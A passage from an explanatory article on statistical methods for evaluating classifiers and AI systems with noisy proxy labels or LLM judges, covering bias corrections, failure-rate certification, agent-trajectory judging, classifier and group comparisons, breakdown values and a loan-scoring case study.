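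The other two models did not narrow the range, which stayed at 0.497–0.707 even with the full pattern of verdicts. Replacing the estimated rates with lower confidence limits widened it to 0.468–0.744. Storing only the number of "toxic" votes per response, with averaged error rates, widened the original range to 0.348–0.731, because a vote from GPT-4 then counts no more than one from Claude 2. For a further 28,194 responses with only vote counts on record, the upper bound was 1.

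When one model answers the same question several times, the votes are interchangeable, so counting them loses no information. The distribution of counts can give tighter bounds than the average count alone. In a simulation with five prompts and a true share of 0.65, the average count gave a range of 0.38 to 0.81, assuming an average sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.70. Using the full distribution narrowed the range to 0.48 to 0.78.

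### Certifying that failures are rare

A developer may only need to show that a system's failure rate is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines many judge verdicts with a small calibration sample. Here the judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. If the failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share FPR + (TPR − FPR)α of the system's outputs. The test certifies the system only if the observed share is below this figure by a margin that covers the sampling error in the verdicts and in the estimates of both rates.

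Suppose the failure rate must be below 25% and people have labelled 100 outputs. The judge flags 18 of the 20 failures and 8 of the 80 successes, so its estimated true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.90 and 0.10. At a 25% failure rate, it would flag 30% of outputs. With 10,000 verdicts and a 5% significance level, the system passes if the judge flags less than 25.0%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 19%. If the evaluator knew the judge's rates exactly, the cut-off would be 29.2%, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 24%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the judge's rates the oracle gap.

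To narrow the gap, they suggest restricting the judge's rates to a plausible range. The certificate then depends on that range being correct. Suppose the evaluator takes the rates of 0.90 and 0.10 as known, but the judge catches only 70% of failures. A system that fails 30% of the time would have 28% of its outputs flagged, below the cut-off of 29.2%. With 10,000 verdicts, the test would certify this unsafe system more than 99% of the time, and more verdicts would raise that probability further.

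Even with estimated rates, the 5% guarantee is approximate. Feng and colleagues say it holds in finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks like one over the square root of the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration sample. With 20 failures, that term may not be small. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the false certification rate stayed at about 5%. Prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the systems that deserved certification, which fits the variance ordering above. Feng and colleagues defend their own test as a diagnostic because it shows which of the judge's error rates is causing problems.

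### Judges whose errors depend on the case

All these corrections assume that error rates from the calibration sample apply to the new outputs. That is doubtful for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools. A judge evaluates an agent by reading its trajectory, the record of those steps. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which the sensitivity of three judges fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of trajectories to 0.18–0.48 on the longest. The analysis does not establish that length itself caused the drop.

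Let s and t be the judge's average sensitivity and specificity in the calibration sample, and s′ and t′ its averages on one agent's trajectories. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the inversion formula is off by

[θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t′)] / (s + t − 1)

For example, suppose a judge has a calibrated sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. One agent succeeds 60% of the time but takes long routes, on which the judge's sensitivity is 0.60, so its corrected score is 0.43. Another agent succeeds 50% of the time by short routes, on which the sensitivity is 0.90, so its corrected score is 0.57. The corrected scores reverse the agents' true order, even though the judge treats identical trajectories the same way.

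Ameur and colleagues ran 250 simulations with four agents. The single correction had a bias of up to 0.245, even when it used the judge's exact average rates. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never recovered the full ranking of the agents. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's episodes and the evaluator used a corrected score with cross-fitting, the bias stayed below 0.003 and coverage was about 94% to 95%. The evidence is semi-synthetic, so the size of the problem for real agents remains uncertain.

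Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory would remove the bias, but it takes many labels. The researchers divided trajectories into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 calibration labels, the kinds with enough labels covered only 21% of the target trajectories, and the average error was 0.188. With 4,800, coverage rose to 80%, but the average error was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the target trajectories kept the error at about 0.02.

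For kinds of trajectory with no calibration labels, the evaluator can let the success rate range from 0 to 1, as with cases that have extreme weights. In one example, the covered trajectories contributed 0.445 to the overall success rate and the missing kinds made up 20% of all trajectories, so the overall rate had to be between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 0.431, which was outside the range.

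Evaluators often check results as labels arrive and stop once they look decisive. Ordinary intervals aren't designed for repeated checks. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed them after every episode, for up to 3,000 episodes, every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to hold simultaneously at every check, did so in 99.5%.

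In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use a similar guarantee to decide when to stop testing. Their target is the probability that the next session will reveal a type of failure not seen in earlier sessions. A judge that misses failures makes this probability look too low, so the developer may release the system too early.

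Their first remedy audits a random share of sessions and uses the audits to correct the judge's bias. The second uses the judge's verdict only when an uncertainty score is low enough, and adds a limit on the failures the judge misses. Every true failure must have some chance of being audited, or the judge could miss an entire type of failure forever. The researchers tested both remedies on records of coding agents, stopping when the upper limit on the probability fell below 10%.

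| Labelling method | Reference labels | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Random audits | 896 | 8,943 |
| Uncertainty score | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Random audits needed 71% fewer reference labels but almost three times as many sessions. Using the uncertainty score didn't reduce the number of labels needed. The study used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make its reference labels, so these results don't show how well the methods would work with human labels.

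### Choosing between correction and bounds

The choice depends mainly on which outputs people have labelled. An evaluator can work down this list and stop at the first description that fits.

1. **A random sample of the outputs under evaluation.** Report a point estimate from the efficient estimator, with a confidence interval. This requires no assumption about the judge, so it is the best use of any labelling budget.
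2. **Other outputs, on which the judge probably makes errors at the same rates.** Use the inversion formula, separately for each kind of output if the rates differ. The evaluator needs a reason to expect the same rates, such as the same judge, prompt and type of task, and needs both correct and incorrect labelled outputs of each kind.
3. **Other outputs that leave some kinds uncovered.** Correct the covered kinds, let the rest vary from 0 to 1, and report the range.
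4. **Enough outputs to defend only minimum rates for the judge.** Report the bounds that those minimums imply, using lower confidence limits for the rates.
5. **None.** Report bounds from a label model only if there is an independent reason to trust it, and show how they change as its probabilities move. If the only evidence is that the judges agree, report no estimate of accuracy.

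## Comparing classifiers and groups, and reporting how much error a conclusion survives

Evaluators often want to know whether one classifier is more accurate than another, or whether a classifier works equally well for two groups of people. Suppose a stricter classifier flags only 1,500 of the 2,000 cases flagged in the running example. The 500 it leaves out have the same proxy rate (0.70) and agreement rate (0.90) as the rest. The stricter classifier's accuracy is then between 0.78 and 0.90, and the original's is between 0.80 and 0.92. Subtracting the stricter classifier's range from the original's gives a difference between −0.10 and 0.14, so the evaluator can't tell which classifier is more accurate.

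Most of that range is impossible. The original can trail by 0.10 only if all 600 proxy errors count both against it and in favor of the stricter classifier. But the two classifiers make the same prediction in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, and an error in any of those cases affects both in the same direction.

### Bounding the difference itself

Call the original classifier h1 and the stricter one h2. Subtracting their accuracy formulas gives

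accuracy of h1 − accuracy of h2 = E[(h1 − h2)(2Y* − 1)]

The first factor is zero wherever the classifiers agree. It equals 1 in the 500 cases that only the original classifier flags, so the difference in accuracy is 0.05 × (2μ* − 1), where μ* is the true rate among those cases. That rate is between 0.60 and 0.80, so the difference is between 0.01 and 0.03. The original classifier is therefore more accurate, even though the two accuracy ranges overlap almost completely.

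The direct range is a twelfth as wide because only 50 of the proxy's 600 errors fall in cases where the classifiers disagree. The evaluator therefore needs to know the proxy's error rate in those cases specifically. If they know only that the proxy is wrong in 10% of all 2,000 flagged cases, all 200 errors could be false alarms among the 500 disagreements, or up to 150 could be missed positives there. The difference in accuracy could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.05. An evaluator who still has to choose can compare the worst outcomes, which are a loss of 0.02 in accuracy from keeping the original and a loss of 0.05 from switching.

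This also means that any new labels should go to the disagreements. If people label a random 100 of the 500 disagreements, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.005. If they label a random 100 of all 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.022, because only about five of those will be disagreements.

The difference in accuracy is a measure of overall performance with β0 = −(h1 − h2) and β1 = 2(h1 − h2), so the same cross-fitted scores and intervals apply. Suppose the agreement rate for the 500 comes from 55 labelled cases of the same kind, a quarter of the 220 flagged labels used earlier. The 95% interval for the true difference is then about 0.003 to 0.038. This excludes zero, but 55 labels would contain only five or six proxy errors, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

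Other measures gain from the direct approach too. All differences below are the original minus the stricter classifier.

| Measure | Original | Stricter | Subtracting the ranges | Bounding the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| True positive rate | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.63 | −0.13 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.24 |
| False positive rate | 0.050 to 0.105 | 0.037 to 0.080 | −0.030 to 0.068 | 0.012 to 0.027 |
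| Precision | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

The difference in true positive rates is E[(h1 − h2)μ*] / E[μ*]. Cases where the classifiers agree cancel out of the numerator but stay in the denominator, so uncertainty about their outcomes still widens the range. The signs in the second and third rows were known in advance, because a classifier that flags everything another does and more can't catch fewer positives or raise fewer false alarms.

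Which classifier to use depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed positive. If a false alarm is less than 1.5 times as bad, the original classifier is better at every true rate between 0.60 and 0.80. If it is more than four times as bad, the stricter classifier is better throughout that range. Between those ratios, the data don't determine which is better.

### Comparing a new policy with the current one

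*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation when an existing policy determines which outcomes are observed. A hospital might want to know whether an algorithm would choose patients for a program better than its doctors do, but have outcomes only for the patients the doctors chose. Patients whom neither the doctors nor the algorithm would choose have unknown outcomes, but they add the same amount to both accuracies and so drop out of the difference. The more uncertain these patients' outcomes are, the more the range narrows when the difference is bounded directly instead of by bounding each accuracy separately.

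In that setting the direct approach doesn't help with precision, because the patients whom both policies select all have recorded outcomes and there is no shared uncertainty to cancel. With a proxy, the true outcomes of the 1,500 cases that both classifiers flag are uncertain, so the last row of the table improves.

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a synthetic version of the hospital data behind the study of racial bias in risk scores. They compared the existing policy, in which doctors enrolled patients after seeing an algorithmic risk score, with one that applied a cut-off at the 55th percentile of predicted cost, with no doctor involved. They assumed a marginal sensitivity model, which limits how strongly a patient's odds of enrollment can depend on the unseen outcome, here to a factor of 1.2. Rambachan and colleagues show that such a model implies the Γ restriction, with factors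 of 1/1.2 and 1.2.

The comparison used negative predictive value, the share of unselected patients who are truly negative. The direct range showed that this value was lower for the algorithm-only policy than for the existing one in every subgroup except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. When a missed patient was weighted ten times as heavily as an unnecessary enrollment, the direct range also showed a higher expected loss for the algorithm-only policy.

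These results provide little evidence about the real program. Only about 1% of patients in the data were enrolled, which would have made the ranges uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore built a sample from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrollment rate to about 18%. They caution that the analysis is not a conclusive assessment of either policy. In their simulations with small samples, the direct range covered the true difference less often than the wider one, because a narrow range leaves less room for estimation error.

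They suggest that the method could extend to noisy labels but don't develop the extension. For accuracy, an evaluator needs only the formula above and the agreement rates for the cases in dispute.

### Comparing groups

Two groups of people have no cases in common, so the proxy's errors don't cancel when an evaluator compares a classifier's performance between them. If the assumptions apply to each group separately, the errors can be arranged in the worst way in one group and the best way in the other, so subtracting one group's performance range from the other's gives sharp bounds on the difference. Rambachan and colleagues prove this sharpness for overall performance. For positive-class performance they claim only that the subtraction is valid, but it is also sharp if group membership is one of the covariates. An assumption that links the groups, such as an unknown but equal proxy sensitivity,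 can make the subtracted bounds wider than necessary.

A common shortcut is to compare apparent performance and assume that the proxy's errors affect both groups equally. If they don't, the comparison can show a false disparity or hide a real one. For example, if arrest is the proxy for offending, police might arrest every offender in group A but only half of those in group B, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

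| | Group A | Group B, same true rate as A | Group B, lower true rate than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Offenders arrested | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Offenders flagged | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 140 | 140 | 80 |
| True false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, the classifier treats the groups identically but appears to flag innocent people in group B more often, because 90 of the people it seems to have wrongly flagged did offend. In the last column, it wrongly flags people in group A almost twice as often as people in group B, but the apparent rates are equal.

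In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) analyzed how far such errors could distort assessments of the risk scores that courts use. Using two criminal justice datasets, they found that even small biases in the arrest label could call an assessment's conclusions into question.

Fawkes and colleagues repeated the COMPAS part of that analysis with a numerical solver instead of formulas. The original analysis assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending had done so, which leaves unrecorded offenses as the only errors. Under that assumption, the solver reproduced the earlier bounds at every point they checked. When they added the independence assumption that makes the apparent false negative rate equal the true one, the bounds on the false positive rate and precision became much tighter.

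But independence is doubtful when police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can give a false sense of security. They advise analysts to run the analysis with few assumptions first, so they can see which later assumptions the results depend on.

In a larger experiment, they trained three kinds of model on 14 datasets to satisfy various fairness criteria, then measured how far the models could violate those criteria as label errors increased. Demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates, was the most robust. Label errors can't affect it because it doesn't use the outcome, but for the same reason it can't show whether the flags are correct. Equal precision was the most fragile, and the arrest example has the same pattern. In the middle column, group B's apparent precision is 0.28 when its true precision is 0.56,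 a much larger error than in its false positive rate.

Combining label errors with missing people increased the violation of equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates) that the data could not rule out. For one model trained on census income data, wrong labels for up to 5% of people and missing records for another 5% were enough to make the largest possible violation consistent with the data. A limit on the overall error rate allows all the errors to fall in one group. If a group makes up 10% of the population and a fifth of its members are positive, errors in 2% of all labels could affect every positive in the group. The evaluator therefore needs a separate limit on the proxy's errors for each group.

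### Breakdown values

Readers may not accept an evaluator's figure for the proxy's error rate. The evaluator can instead report the breakdown value, which is the smallest amount of error at which a conclusion might no longer hold. Readers can then judge whether the proxy has that much error.

The original classifier is more accurate than the other as long as the true rate among the 500 disputed cases is above one half. The proxy rate there is 0.70, so the conclusion holds until the proxy is wrong in 20% of those cases, twice the assumed error rate. An evaluator who knows only the proxy's total number of errors can't rule out that they all fall among the disputed cases. The conclusion is then guaranteed only if the proxy makes fewer than 100 errors in all 10,000 cases, but it makes about 600.

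A conclusion that depends on two error rates has a set of breakdown values. One example is the claim that the original classifier catches at least 40% of positives. If the proxy's error rate among flagged cases stays at 10%, the claim holds until the rate among unflagged cases rises from 5% to 12.5%. If the unflagged rate stays at 5%, the flagged rate can reach 30%. If both rates grow in proportion, they can reach about 1.86 times their assumed values.

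For these calculations, the evaluator should treat each error rate as a maximum, so that the range only widens as the rate increases. If the rates are treated as exact, the range can shift instead, and a conclusion that fails at one error rate may hold again at a higher one.

Breakdown values also work for group comparisons. In the arrest example, the apparent false positive rate was 0.27 in group B and 0.20 in group A. Suppose the evaluator knows that arrest records capture every offender in group A, but doesn't know how many offenders they miss in group B. If the classifier flagged all the unrecorded offenders, 75 of them among group B's 1,000 people would be enough to remove the disparity. The evaluator can compare that figure with other evidence, such as surveys of crime victims.

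A method that produces wider ranges than necessary gives a breakdown value that is too low. In one of Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, computing a range directly for the difference in true positive rates showed a difference until the sensitivity factor reached 2.3, while computing a separate range for each rate showed one only until 1.4.

### The Australian loan study

Rambachan and colleagues report a breakdown value in their study of personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They used the Γ restriction on unfunded applicants' default rates instead of a proxy. They trained a credit score on funded applications, 2.0% of which defaulted within five months, and evaluated it on separate data.

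With Γ = 1, the area under the score's ROC curve was 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With Γ = 1.5, it could be from 0.575 to 0.705. These limits come from the upper and lower ROC curves, so the sharp range may be narrower. The score ranks applicants better than chance across the whole range, since even the lower limit is above 0.5.

They then compared applicants below and above the median income. At Γ = 1, the reported mean square error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. The ranges for the two groups first met at Γ = 1.69. To argue that the disparity might not exist among all applicants, someone would have to believe that unfunded applicants can be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

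That belief is necessary but not sufficient. The ranges meet at 1.69 only if unfunded higher-income applicants default at close to 1.69 times the funded rate while unfunded lower-income applicants default at about the same rate as funded ones. If the multiple were the same in both groups, both errors would rise together and the gap would probably remain. On the other hand, 1.69 comes from estimated bounds, and the confidence limits around those bounds would meet at a lower multiple.

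The reported errors are probably root mean square errors. If 2% of borrowers default, giving everyone a score of 0.02 produces a mean square error of about 0.020, whose square root is 0.14. The study's overall figure is 0.143. If that were a mean square error, the credit score would be seven times worse than the constant score. The upper bound of 0.182 at Γ = 2 also fits. Doubling the default rate for the unfunded two thirds would raise the overall rate to about 3.3%, and the corresponding root mean square error is about 0.18.

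Taking square roots doesn't change which of two numbers is larger, so the breakdown value of 1.69 is unaffected, but the size of the disparity changes. The paper describes the error as 24.2% larger for lower-income applicants. If the figures are square roots, the mean square error is about 54% larger.

The disparity in mean square error survives a good deal of unobserved difference between funded and unfunded applicants, but it may only mean that one group defaults more often, not that the score is worse for that group. When defaults are rare, mean square error is close to the default rate for almost any sensible score, so a group that defaults more often will have a larger error even if the score ranks its members equally well. The areas under the ROC curve suggest that this happened here. With Γ = 1, they were 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income ones, and with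 Γ = 1.25 the two ranges overlapped almost entirely.

The assumption about unfunded applicants can also affect who gets a loan. A cautious score predicts the highest default risk allowed by Γ = 2. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

### What a report of bounds should state

- The true outcome, the proxy and the population, with the number of cases that have true outcomes and how someone chose them.
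- Each assumption about the proxy, in words that a specialist in the subject could dispute. "The proxy is wrong in at most 10% of flagged cases and 5% of unflagged ones" is easier to challenge than a symbol.
- The source of every error rate, and whether the rate is exact or a maximum. If the rate comes from another population, the report should explain why it carries over.
- The apparent performance next to the bounds, such as an apparent accuracy of 0.86 and a range of 0.80 to 0.92.
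- The bounds under the weakest defensible assumptions, followed by the bounds after each further assumption.
- Whether the bounds are sharp or only valid, and any smoothing or simplification that changed their width.
- A confidence interval, labelled as an interval for the true value or for the whole range. For cross-fitted estimates, this should come with the learners, the number of folds and splits, the largest weights, and the number of proxy errors among the labelled cases.
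- For two classifiers, bounds on the difference itself, the number of cases on which they disagree, and the evidence about the proxy in those cases.
- For two groups, a separate error rate for each. If the evaluator assumed a common rate, the report should say so and show how far the rates could diverge before the conclusion changed.
- A breakdown value for each main conclusion, with whatever evidence there is about whether the proxy's errors could be that common.
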